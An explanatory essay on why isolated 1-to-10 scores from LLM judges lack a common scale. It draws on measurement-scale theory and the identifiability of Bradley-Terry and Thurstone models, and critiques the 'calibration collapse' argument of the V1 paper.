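# Calibration collapse: why scores given to answers in isolation lack a comparable scale

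## What is an isolated score, and what would make two of them comparable?

An isolated score is a number that a judge, human or machine, gives to one answer without seeing any other candidate or a correct answer to check it against. Language models now produce such scores in bulk, grading both their own output and that of other models. Whether an 8 given to one answer means the same as an 8 given to another depends on what, if anything, fixes the zero and the step size of the scale.

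Suppose a language model writes 16 programs to solve one programming problem and may submit only one. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the following procedure as a baseline for choosing it. The model receives the problem and one of its programs, with instructions to act as an expert code reviewer, trace the program mentally on test cases, and finish with a whole number from 1 to 10, where 1 means incorrect, 5 borderline, and 10 correct and robust. The model scores all 16 programs this way, never seeing two together, and the program with the highest score is submitted.

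On one problem, about assigning elements to groups by divisibility, 4 of the 16 programs were correct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, gave 12 of the 16 a full 10, so at least eight of those twelve were wrong, and there was no way to tell which from the scores. The program selected was a brute-force search that passed the sample cases but ran out of time on large inputs. On another problem, the only correct program got an 8, while a wrong one got a 10. Singh and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the failure happens.

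### The vocabulary

Machine-learning papers also call isolated scoring *pointwise* or *absolute* scoring. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers together and decides which is better. The judge can give its verdict as a choice, which Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call pairwise ranking in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, or as a pair of numbers, which they call pairwise scoring. They ask for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because a model may favour an answer for its position. In *V1*, the judge rates both answers in a comparison from 1 to 10, using the same description of the scale as for isolated ratings. Isolated and pairwise scores can therefore look exactly alike, even though the judge sees one answer in the first case and two in the second.

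Judging is reference-free when the judge has no correct answer or example of a good answer to compare against. A marker with an answer key can mark a sum right or wrong, so the scale hardly matters. Many tasks have no answer key, and even when one exists, a model choosing among its own attempts usually doesn't have it.

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers usually train it on pairwise comparisons, then use the number as a training signal for other models or to choose among finished answers. A verifier judges whether a proposed solution is correct. It may be a separate model or, as with the 16 programs, the same model that wrote the solution.

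Best-of-N selection means sampling N answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. It works only if the pool contains a good answer and the scores rank that answer first. Here, *context* means whatever stays fixed while a judge scores a set of answers: the prompt, the judge, the instructions and the occasion.

### What a number on a scale licenses

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years arguing over whether sensations can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought the committee really disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by how one can change all their numbers at once and still keep the scale fit for its purpose. Length can be measured equally well in inches or centimetres, so no conclusion about length should depend on the choice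 of unit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the modern name for these changes, admissible (or permissible) transformations.

Stevens listed four kinds of scale: nominal (numbers used only as labels, as on football shirts), ordinal, interval and ratio. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, added several more, including the absolute and difference scales. They also gave the test that matters most for scores, which is that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation.

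Temperature shows how the test works. Suppose yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. The claim "today is 10 per cent hotter than yesterday" is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, so it does not describe the weather. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second whether we measure in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

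A probability is at the other extreme, on an absolute scale. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this kind of scale with counting the people in a room, which leaves no unit or zero to choose. A probability, read as a frequency, is one count divided by another, so it leaves no such choice either. If a judge gives each of a large group of answers a probability of 0.8, about eight in ten of them should be correct. Giving them 0.9 instead would mean that about nine in ten should be correct, and checking the answers could show that to be false.

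The table shows how the test applies to scores for answers. Its example of a difference scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that choices reflect each item's latent utility, an unobserved quality value. In this model, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their latent utilities.

| Scale | Change that leaves its meaning intact | Example | A statement it licenses |
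|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Answer A is better than answer B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | A leads B by twice as much as C leads D |
| Difference | Adding any constant | Bradley-Terry utilities | A leads B by 1.5 |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | A has twice the value of B |
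| Absolute | None | A count, a probability | A has the value 0.8 |

A quantity called "absolute" may not be on an absolute scale. Absolute temperature, in kelvins, is on a ratio scale instead, because the size of the degree is a convention. In machine learning, an "absolute score" is one the judge gave without making a comparison, and that procedure does not put the score on an absolute scale.

The even spacing of the labels on a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't determine its scale type. Suppes and Zinnes argue that an instrument's reading gets its scale type from the measurement the instrument is based on, so nobody can identify the scale type by inspecting the divisions on the dial. They call instruments that have no such measurement "pseudopointer" instruments, and they include mental tests and questionnaires among them. In their view, one can still treat the reading as a plain count of divisions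 and ask whether it predicts anything useful, as a test score may predict success in college. An isolated rating of a program looks like a case of this kind, so its value depends on how well it predicts which programs work.

The judge's instructions only partly define what a score means. For mathematics, the prompt in *V1* describes 10 as certainly correct, 8 as very likely correct and 5 as uncertain, which comes close to a probability in words. For code, the same scale runs from incorrect through borderline to "correct & robust", which mixes the chance of being right with the quality of the work. An 8 for a contest answer therefore means something different from an 8 for a program, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

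Which calculations are valid depends on the scores' scale type. Suppose one system earns 5 and 5 on two tasks and another earns 2 and 7. The first leads on average, 5 to 4.5. If the scores are only ordinal, changing every 7 to a 9 is allowed because it preserves their order, but it puts the second system ahead, 5.5 to 5. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores. He called the practice "illegal", conceded that it often led to fruitful results, and advised more caution the more unequal the steps between scores might be. Best-of-N selection needs only an ordinal scale, because the highest score remains the highest under any change that preserves the order.

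### "Calibration collapse"

Singh and colleagues, at UC Berkeley, Mila, Together AI and NVIDIA, used the phrase "calibration collapse" in March 2026 for the failure of isolated self-verification, which they attributed to the lack of a comparative reference. They presented the work, *V1*, at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Neither the conference abstract nor the lay summary uses the phrase. The lay summary states more plainly that scores are unreliable when a model grades each attempt alone, and that a confidently stated wrong answer often wins. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) uses the same phrase for an unrelated theorem, under which three ways of averaging a forecasting error give the same number.

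Forecasters use "calibration" more strictly than Singh and colleagues do, to mean agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A judge can be well calibrated in this sense and still be useless for choosing between answers. In the earlier problem, where 4 of 16 programs were correct, a judge that gave every program a 25 per cent probability of being correct would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but its scores would not show which program to submit. Such a judge lacks resolution, the other half of forecasting skill. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) illustrates the difference with a reliable classifier that gives 80 per cent half the time and 20 per cent the other half. Its resolution is above zero because its forecasts separate the cases.

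In this vocabulary, much of what *V1* describes as lost calibration is lost resolution. Its complaint that models over-score plausible but wrong solutions comes close to describing lost calibration in the strict sense. If a 10 means anything like certainty, a judge that gives twelve programs a 10 when at most four of them are right is badly overconfident. But the main experiments in *V1* test ranking, since they measure whether the chosen answer is correct.

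*V1* makes three separate claims in arguing for the collapse. The first is that the scale is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would not fix it uniquely. Singh and colleagues hold that choice models such as Bradley-Terry do not identify latent utilities, so absolute scores have no common scale. The scale could lack a fixed offset (a constant that can be added to every score in one context without changing any comparison within it), a fixed unit (the size of one step), or both. This claim is about the mathematics of a model, so if it is true, it applies even to a perfectly consistent judge who supplies unlimited data.

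The second claim is that scores shift with context: the same answer would get a different number from another judge, under other instructions or on another day. Only observation of actual judges can settle that. The third is that scores saturate, bunching at the top of the scale as the twelve 10s did and leaving many answers tied. A longer scale is the obvious cure, and it may not work. When Wang and colleagues took the most likely grade of the model GPT-4o as its verdict, pairs of answers tied 17 per cent of the time on a scale of 9 grades and 20 per cent of the time on a scale of 99. (For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, ties did fall, from 35 to 24 per cent.)

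A thermometer can have any of the corresponding faults without the others. It may not be marked as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Its reading may change depending on who holds it. Or its tube may end at 40 degrees, so every hotter liquid reads 40.

### One prompt or many

How much each fault matters depends on how the scores are used. If someone is choosing among 16 programs for one problem, adding 3 to every score doesn't change which program they submit. A missing offset is therefore harmless in this case, as is leniency that raises all 16 scores equally. Saturation, however, is harmful because it removes the order that the choice depends on.

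Suppose a company automatically submits the best program for a problem if it scores at least 8, and otherwise passes the problem to an engineer. This rule compares scores across problems. If the judge is two points more generous on string problems than on graph problems, the company will submit weak string programs without review and hold back good graph programs, even if the judge ranks the candidates for each problem perfectly. Averaging scores over a benchmark carries the same risk.

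*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two problems separately. The paper is about search, so queries take the place of prompts and documents take the place of answers. A language model judged the documents for each query relative to one another, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these judgements. They then gave each query its own offset and stretching factor, estimated from yes/no questions that the judge answered about all documents. On one set of queries, the stretching factor ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th, so the same gap in score could mean a difference in relevance three times as large on one query as on another.

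This kind of adjustment cannot change the order of documents within a query, but the correlation between a query's mean score and human annotators' mean grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. All of that gain therefore came from making scores comparable across queries.

Singh and colleagues say that absolute scores have no common scale, whereas Schmidt and colleagues say that absolute grades share a scale across queries and scores from relative judgements do not. In Schmidt and colleagues' account, the problem with absolute grades is that they are too coarse to separate documents of similar relevance. Both groups agree that comparisons are better for ordering a single set of candidates. They disagree about comparison across prompts, and the selection experiments in *V1* don't test this because each one picks among answers to the same problem.

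## What do comparisons reveal about the utilities behind them?

Choice models such as Bradley-Terry use judgments that one item is better than another to assign each item a number. Singh and colleagues attribute the lack of a common scale to these models. Whether the numbers share a zero or a unit depends on the assumptions made about the judge and on which items the judge compared.

### Noise turns verdicts into distances

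In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that no physical instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. The same person comparing the same two specimens on two occasions may give opposite verdicts. Thurstone therefore supposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks the specimen whose impression is higher at that moment.

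The typical value is the latent utility $u$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the fluctuations is what Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A generous mood that lifts both impressions makes $r$ positive. In the simplest version, Case V, Thurstone assumed that all the dispersions are equal and $r$ is zero.

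We can measure how far apart two specimens are because repeated comparisons between them give inconsistent results. If one wins 71 per cent of the time, we learn roughly how far ahead it is, relative to the size of the fluctuations, whereas winning every time would show only that it is better.

Bradley and Terry reached a very similar model in 1952 by a different route. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes it, they gave each item a positive "worth" $\pi$ and set the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$. Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929. Writing $u = \log \pi$ turns it into

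$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

which is the logistic function of the utility gap. It is also what Thurstone's story gives if each impression has independent noise of a fixed size from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of the normal. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent arguments for the logistic form, including a proof that it is the simplest model under one explicit measure of simplicity and some plausible constraints.

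To fit the model, one looks for the worths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If $i$ beat $j$ on $a_{ij}$ of their $n_{ij}$ comparisons, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_{i<j} \frac{\pi_i^{a_{ij}}\,\pi_j^{a_{ji}}}{(\pi_i + \pi_j)^{n_{ij}}}$$

When the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, each item's total wins equal the total the model predicts. In Bradley's taste test example, people made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The versions won 66, 205, 56 and 45 times, and their fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Based on these worths, the second version should beat the first 83 per cent of the time. It won 112 of their 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent.

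The Bradley-Terry model is restrictive enough for data to contradict it. With sixteen programs, it has to reproduce the win rates of all 120 pairs using 15 free numbers. If A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, then under the model A must beat C 88.1 per cent of the time. No set of utilities fits a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the taste test the model fitted well (a chi-square statistic of 2.02 on 2 degrees of freedom), and Bradley says that good fits were usual in his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer products.

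### Every prompt has its own zero

Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, because

$$(u_i + c) - (u_j + c) = u_i - u_j$$

and the win probability depends only on that gap. Bradley and Terry had the same freedom in another form, since multiplying every worth by the same number leaves $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ alone. They removed it by requiring the worths to sum to 1, which is a convention and not a finding.

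The data that developers use to train reward models leaves much more freedom. Each record contains a prompt $x$ and two answers to it, one preferred and one rejected. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + c(x)$ then give the same preference probabilities for any function $c$ of the prompt. The proof is the line above with $c(x)$ in place of $c$. A thousand prompts therefore leave a thousand free constants, instead of the one left by a single set of items compared with each other.

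Suppose prompts A and B have three answers each. The answers to A have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the answers to B have utilities 5, 4 and 3.

| | Best beats middle | Middle beats worst | Best beats worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (2, 1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Prompt B (5, 4, 3) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

On these numbers, B's worst answer is better than A's best and would beat it in 73 per cent of comparisons. Subtracting 6 from every utility on prompt B gives −1, −2 and −3. The second row of the table stays the same, but B's worst answer would now beat A's best less than 1 per cent of the time. More within-prompt comparisons can't show which set of utilities is right, because both sets predict the same results for all of them.

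A trained reward model outputs one number for each answer, so it has some particular $c(x)$, but the comparisons didn't determine it. Weights that the model shares across prompts complicate this a little. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the number of tests a program passes and the difficulty of the problem. Programs for the same problem differ in how many tests they pass, so comparisons can determine the weight on that feature. Difficulty is the same for both programs in every comparison, so that term cancels and its weight could be anything. The difference between the model's scores for two programs written for different problems therefore depends partly on the assumption that a passed test is worth the same on every problem, and partly on a weight that the comparisons didn't determine.

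The free constant can also be useful. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, and it works because $c(x)$ cancels. Zhao sets out the algebra. Suppose we train a model to earn reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model. If the best trained model gives an answer with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and the reference model gives it with probability $p_0(y \mid x)$, then

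$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $c(x)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is too many to enumerate. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. The remaining terms use only probabilities that the two language models can compute.

### Which items the comparisons tie together

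The prompt result is a special case of an older condition on the design of experiments. The condition concerns a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that a judge has compared. If you can get from any point to any other along the lines, the graph is connected, and one constant is free for the whole set. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

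Not every pair needs a direct comparison. In the taste test, nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but both were compared with the first and second, so the model can still predict that the third would beat the fourth about 62 per cent of the time. No comparisons connect the answers to prompt A with the answers to prompt B. Enough comparisons between them would fix the difference between the two prompts' constants, but this requires a judge who can make sense of asking whether this proof is better than that poem, and whose answers follow the same model as before.

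Leaderboards of language models mostly escape the problem because they compare models, not answers. Comparing two models on any prompt adds a line between the same two points in the graph. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) check that the graph is connected before they fit any scores.

A connected graph still doesn't guarantee that a finite sample has a best-fitting set of utilities. Suppose one program beats another in all 10 of their comparisons. A utility gap of 3 gives that result a probability of 0.62, a gap of 5 gives it 0.94, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 0.999. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best.

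Ford's 1957 condition rules this out by requiring that, however the items are split into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. To show what happens when the condition fails, Bradley alters the taste test so that the second and third versions always beat the first and fourth. The fitted worths of the first and fourth fall to zero, so the gap between the two groups is infinite on the utility scale. The gaps inside each group remain finite, because the first version still won 23 of its 57 comparisons with the fourth.

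If Bradley-Terry is true, every item has some chance of beating every other, so enough repeated comparisons will eventually produce the missing upsets. But repetition won't connect a graph if the judge never compares items from its separate pieces. A judge with no noise, such as a language model that returns the same verdict on a pair every time, will never satisfy Ford's condition if its preferences are transitive, so repeating its comparisons can reveal only the order of the items.

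Software often returns finite scores anyway, because it adds a small penalty for large ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *OSCAR* that when several sets of scores fit the data equally well, the penalty determines which set is chosen. With a very light penalty on the sum of squared scores, which is the usual kind, the answers to prompts A and B would both score about 1, 0 and −1. This would look like a finding that the two sets of answers are equally good.

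### The unit is the judge's noise

The Bradley-Terry formula seems to have no noise parameter, but that is because it fixes the amount of noise in advance. To see what this does, suppose the quality of a program is the number of hidden tests it passes, $q$, and that a judge's choices follow

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)/s}}$$

where $s$ measures how noisy the judge is. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these choices recovers $u = q/s$ (up to a constant), so it measures quality in multiples of the noise.

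Suppose $s$ is 2 tests on a short, readable problem and 10 tests on a long, messy one. A program that beats another 73.1 per cent of the time is then ahead by 2 tests on the first problem and by 10 on the second, but the utility gap is 1 in both cases. Equal utility gaps therefore wouldn't mean equal differences in quality, even if we knew the missing constants for both problems.

Thurstone made the dispersion of a specimen the unit of his scale, and in *The Measurement of Value* he calls this unit "frankly subjective". Economists who model choices between products or means of transport call the inverse of $s$ the scale parameter. Train's textbook on discrete choice explains that from one source of data, one can estimate only the product of this parameter and people's tastes. Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out that when the coefficients fitted to two data sets differ by a common factor,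 the only difference may be that one group chose more erratically. One can estimate the relative noise of the two groups by assuming that they have the same tastes. For prompts, a corresponding assumption would be that the answers to every prompt are equally spread out in quality, which is plainly false when one prompt is easy and another is hard.

The noise also includes real disagreement between annotators. If half the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the win rate is 50 per cent, the same as if nobody had a preference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that Bradley-Terry can represent such disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two rewards.

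The stretching factors that Schmidt and colleagues estimated for search queries suggest that the unit can vary a lot in practice.

Noise may also differ between items in the same set. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considers three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. If their dispersions are 2, 3 and 4.5 and their utilities are 0, 2 and 5, the second beats the first 71 per cent of the time. The third beats the second just as often, although the second gap in utility is one and a half times the first. (His article inverts that ratio.) Anyone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the specimens were evenly spaced.

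The data could in principle expose the mistake, because the third specimen should beat the first 84.5 per cent of the time, whereas under equal noise the figure would be 86.6 per cent. But it would take more than a thousand comparisons of that one pair to tell those two figures apart. If the noise is instead uniformly larger on one whole prompt than on another, the difference can't be detected from comparisons within each prompt.

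### Several judges, several units

When several judges compare the same items, it becomes possible to measure how noisy they are relative to each other. Xu and colleagues give each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\gamma_k$, so that

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

with $s_i$ now standing for the shared score of item $i$. A judge with a large $\gamma_k$ reacts decisively to small differences, and one with $\gamma_k$ near zero is tossing a coin. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the same model, which they call BT-σ, except that they divide by a noise parameter where Xu and colleagues multiply by a sensitivity.

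Suppose two judges compare the same answers to prompt A. The first has win rates of 0.731 for neighbouring answers and 0.881 for the best against the worst. The second has 0.622 and 0.731. The utility gaps implied by these rates are half as large for the second judge, so the second judge is half as sensitive. We can conclude this only because the judges saw the same answers. If the second judge had seen answers to prompt B, the gaps might have been smaller because those answers were closer in quality. Qian and colleagues make the corresponding point that, for a single judge, the scores absorb the noise parameter, which carries no information.

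Different prompts are usually in that position because they have no answers in common. Comparisons can therefore reveal a sensitivity for each judge, up to a common factor, but not one for each prompt.

Even with shared items, the data don't fully determine the scores and sensitivities. Xu and colleagues prove that, as long as the scores aren't all equal, one can still only add a constant to every score, or multiply every score by a factor and divide every sensitivity by the same factor. They remove this ambiguity by convention, centring the scores and the logarithms of the sensitivities at zero. Liu and colleagues instead set one reference judge's sensitivity to 1, then report the probability that a judge of average sensitivity would prefer one candidate to the other. This probability passes the test of Suppes and Zinnes because no admissible change of scale affects it.

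*OSCAR* shows why a judge's fitted sensitivity can be a misleading measure of its reliability. Many language models favor the first answer they see. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes that advantage, but it doesn't restore the sensitivity. When position decides most verdicts, a difference in quality can move the average only a little, so the judge looks insensitive.

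For answers of nearly equal quality, Liu and colleagues found that the fitted sensitivity is about $1 - D^2$ times the true value, where $D$ is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 90 per cent of the time has $D = 0.8$, so its fitted sensitivity is about 36 per cent of the true value. They tested the formula on 15 language-model judges, using separate prompts to estimate the position effect and to refit the sensitivities. The logarithms of the observed and predicted factors had a correlation of 0.99, which strongly supports the formula. For one judge, Llama-4-Scout, the fitted sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the statistical model included position.

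So the "noise" that sets the unit is everything that influences the verdicts but that the fitted model leaves out. Adding a term for position changes the unit, and adding one for length or style might too.

Judges may also differ in ways that no choice of unit can account for. Bradley recounts an experiment from the 1952 paper in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one taster and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling the two tasters' results gives the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which looks like near-indifference, although that describes neither taster.

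Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, construct a similar case for code. An expert prefers a terse, correct answer to a polished one with a fatal bug, and two generalists prefer the polished one. When their judgments are pooled, the correct answer wins only 31 per cent of the time, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong conclusion more certain. Giving each judge a positive sensitivity can't represent the conflict, because sensitivities rescale the shared scores without reversing their order. Yu and colleagues instead give each judge a separate set of scores and split them into a consensus and a structured disagreement. If a judge's comparison graph is connected, the comparisons determine that judge's scores up to a constant.

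### Letting the noise vary from answer to answer

Some recent reward models go back to Thurstone's fuller model and predict two numbers for each answer, a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The hope is that $s$ will show where people disagree. With independent normal noise, the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

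Fang and colleagues prove that this probability does not change if we add a constant $b$ to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number $c$. For example, the first answer has a 76 per cent chance of winning whether the means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 30 and 20 with standard deviations of 10.

The result uses one $b$ and one $c$ for the entire model. If every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, though, the same algebra lets both numbers differ from prompt to prompt, because the numerator and denominator of the fraction still scale together. Each prompt then has a free zero and a free unit. A standard deviation of 10 on one prompt and 1 on another may differ only because the prompts have different values of $c$, so a rule such as "send an answer to a human if its predicted standard deviation is above 5" has no fixed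 meaning under such a model.

Bradley-Terry avoids the second freedom only by assuming it away. It holds the noise fixed everywhere, and that assumption supplies the unit.

Thurstone encountered this problem in 1927 when he counted his unknowns. With $n$ specimens there are $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. If the noise is uncorrelated, there are $2n$ unknowns, a utility and a dispersion for each specimen. He used one specimen's utility as the zero and its dispersion as the unit, which left $2n - 2$ unknowns. He concluded that the smallest soluble problem has four specimens, with six equations for six unknowns. Fang and colleagues describe the same two freedoms, the choice of zero and the choice of unit, and remove them with extra labels that record whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds.

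### How much survives as the assumptions weaken

How much a set of comparisons reveals depends on how much we assume about the link, the function that turns a utility gap into a win rate. The table shows what the comparisons leave undetermined within one connected set of items.

| Assumption about the judge | What the comparisons must include | Change that no data can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, noise of fixed size | A connected graph | Adding a constant to every utility |
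| Logistic link, a sensitivity for each judge | Shared items that are not all equal | Adding a constant; multiplying the scores and dividing the sensitivities by one positive number |
| Normal noise that varies between items | At least four items, by Thurstone's count | Adding a constant; multiplying means and standard deviations by one positive number |
| Some increasing link, unknown but the same for all pairs | A rich set of items | Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number |
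| The better item wins more than half the time | Enough pairs to settle the order | Any change that keeps the order |

With a known logistic link, the utility gap is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the win rate, so a win rate of 0.731 always means a gap of 1. The utilities are then determined up to an additive constant, which puts them on the difference scale of Suppes and Zinnes.

If the link is unknown, a win rate can't be converted into a particular utility gap, but a higher win rate still means a larger gap. With enough items, this is sufficient to recover nearly everything about the utilities. If an item loses to a good item exactly as often as it beats a bad one, its utility must be halfway between theirs, whatever the link. Repeatedly finding midpoints in this way marks out the scale as finely as needed. Only the positions of the first two items remain to be chosen, and they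 set the zero and the unit. Debreu proved the general result in 1958, under the condition that the items are dense enough for any intermediate win rate to occur.

A handful of answers to one prompt is far from dense. If we fix the utility of the best of three answers at 2 and the worst at 0, and the best beats the middle one more often than the middle one beats the worst, then the middle answer's utility could be anywhere between 0 and 1. For each value in that range, some increasing link function fits all three win rates.

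Another way to find out which gaps are larger is to look for signs of how strong each preference is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *ResponseRank* that a single verdict gives only the direction of a preference, and that standard reward modelling has to infer the strength by generalising across comparisons. They rank the comparisons themselves by strength, using clues such as how quickly an annotator answered. They note that, under reasonable assumptions, such a ranking fixes utility up to the choice of a zero and a unit. In simulations, their method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But they had to rank response times within groups, for instance one annotator at a time, because response times also depend on context, such as how fast the annotator reads.

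Thurstone believed that the shape of the noise could be tested. If we space the specimens so that impressions of one follow a normal curve, the same spacing should produce normal curves for its neighbours. He argued that only one shape of curve could pass this test for all the specimens. He had no proof that the normal curve was the right one, but he adopted it because it agreed closely with his data, and he suggested trying others.

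The last row of the table makes the weakest assumption, that the better item wins more than half the time. Under that assumption alone, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 are no better supported than 100, 1 and 0. The assumption holds under every model above, except where judges disagree about which item is better. It holds even with Thurstone's unequal dispersions, because with normal noise the item with the higher mean still wins more often than not. Comparisons can therefore order the answers to one prompt without fixing a zero or a unit, but they can't order answers across two prompts that no comparison connects. Even the strongest assumption in the table, a logistic link with fixed noise, gives those answers a common unit but no common zero.

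## Does the Bradley-Terry limit explain why isolated scores rank badly?

*V1* gets from choice models to failed selection in a few sentences. Laid out as steps, the argument is:

1. Choice models such as Bradley-Terry identify latent utilities "only up to monotonic transformations", so any change that keeps the utilities in order fits the data equally well.
2. Absolute scores therefore have no scale that is comparable everywhere.
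3. Isolated scores are therefore noisy, poorly calibrated across contexts, and often too high for plausible but wrong answers.
4. Choosing the answer with the highest isolated score therefore often means choosing a wrong one.

Isolated scores may well rank answers badly, but the Bradley-Terry limit isn't the reason. Singh and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for the opening claim, and in their ICML slides they put that claim next to the example of the twelve 10s, as if one explained the other.

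### What the theorem covers

Bradley-Terry determines utilities up to an additive constant within a connected set of items, so the opening claim is too strong for that model. Doubling utilities of 2, 1 and 0 keeps their order but raises the best answer's chance of beating the middle one from 73.1 to 88.1 per cent, so enough comparisons would show which utilities are right. The claim in *V1* is correct only under the much weaker assumption that the better item wins more than half the time.

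The tournament that Singh and colleagues propose also relies on more than the order of the judge's ratings. A program's final score is the share of its comparisons that it won, with each comparison weighted by the gap between the judge's two ratings. Suppose program X wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6. The gaps are 6 and 1, so X scores 6/7, or 0.857. Program Y wins by 6 to 1 and loses by 5 to 6, so it scores 5/6, or 0.833. If the 9 were a 7, all the ratings would stay in the same order, but X would fall to 4/5 and Y would move ahead. If only the order of the ratings were meaningful, the choice between X and Y would therefore depend on arbitrary numbers.

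A bigger problem is that the theorem is about utilities estimated from comparisons, and prompted ratings aren't estimated that way. Race results can show who tends to beat whom but not how many seconds anyone takes, yet a stopwatch still has a zero. A language model that reads a program and writes a number from 1 to 10 is more like the stopwatch. It may be very inaccurate, but we'd have to check its ratings to find out.

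Programs and contest answers also have an outside standard, since a program either passes the hidden tests or fails them. A judge could in principle score every program by its chance of passing, and a given score would then mean the same thing on every problem.

### A version of the argument for ratings

The argument needs a model of how a judge produces ratings. A simple one is

$$s = f_c(q) + e$$

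where $s$ is the score, $q$ is the answer's quality, and $c$ is the context. The function $f_c$ describes how the judge turns quality into a rating in that context, and $e$ is everything else that moves the rating. Assume for now that $f_c$ is strictly increasing, so that without error a better answer always gets a higher rating.

Suppose we know only that an answer got an 8, and ignore the error. If $f_c(q) = 10q$, its quality is 0.8. If the judge is more generous and $f_c(q) = 5 + 5q$, its quality is 0.6. If $f_c(q) = 10q^2$, its quality is about 0.89. From one score, we can't separate the quality of the answer from the generosity of the judge.

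Scores for more answers in the same context don't help. Take any strictly increasing function $g$, replace every quality $q$ with $g(q)$, and replace $f_c$ with a function that first undoes $g$ and then applies $f_c$. Because

$$f_c\big(g^{-1}(g(q))\big) = f_c(q)$$

every score stays the same. The scores therefore determine the qualities only up to an increasing transformation, which is the claim that *V1* needs. It follows from not knowing $f_c$, though, and has nothing to do with Bradley-Terry.

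If $f_c$ can differ in every context, an answer scored 7 on one prompt could be as good as, or better than, an answer scored 8 on another. So *V1* is right that isolated scores lack a common scale, provided that $f_c$ is unknown and varies between contexts. Whether those conditions hold is a fact about judges that no theorem can establish.

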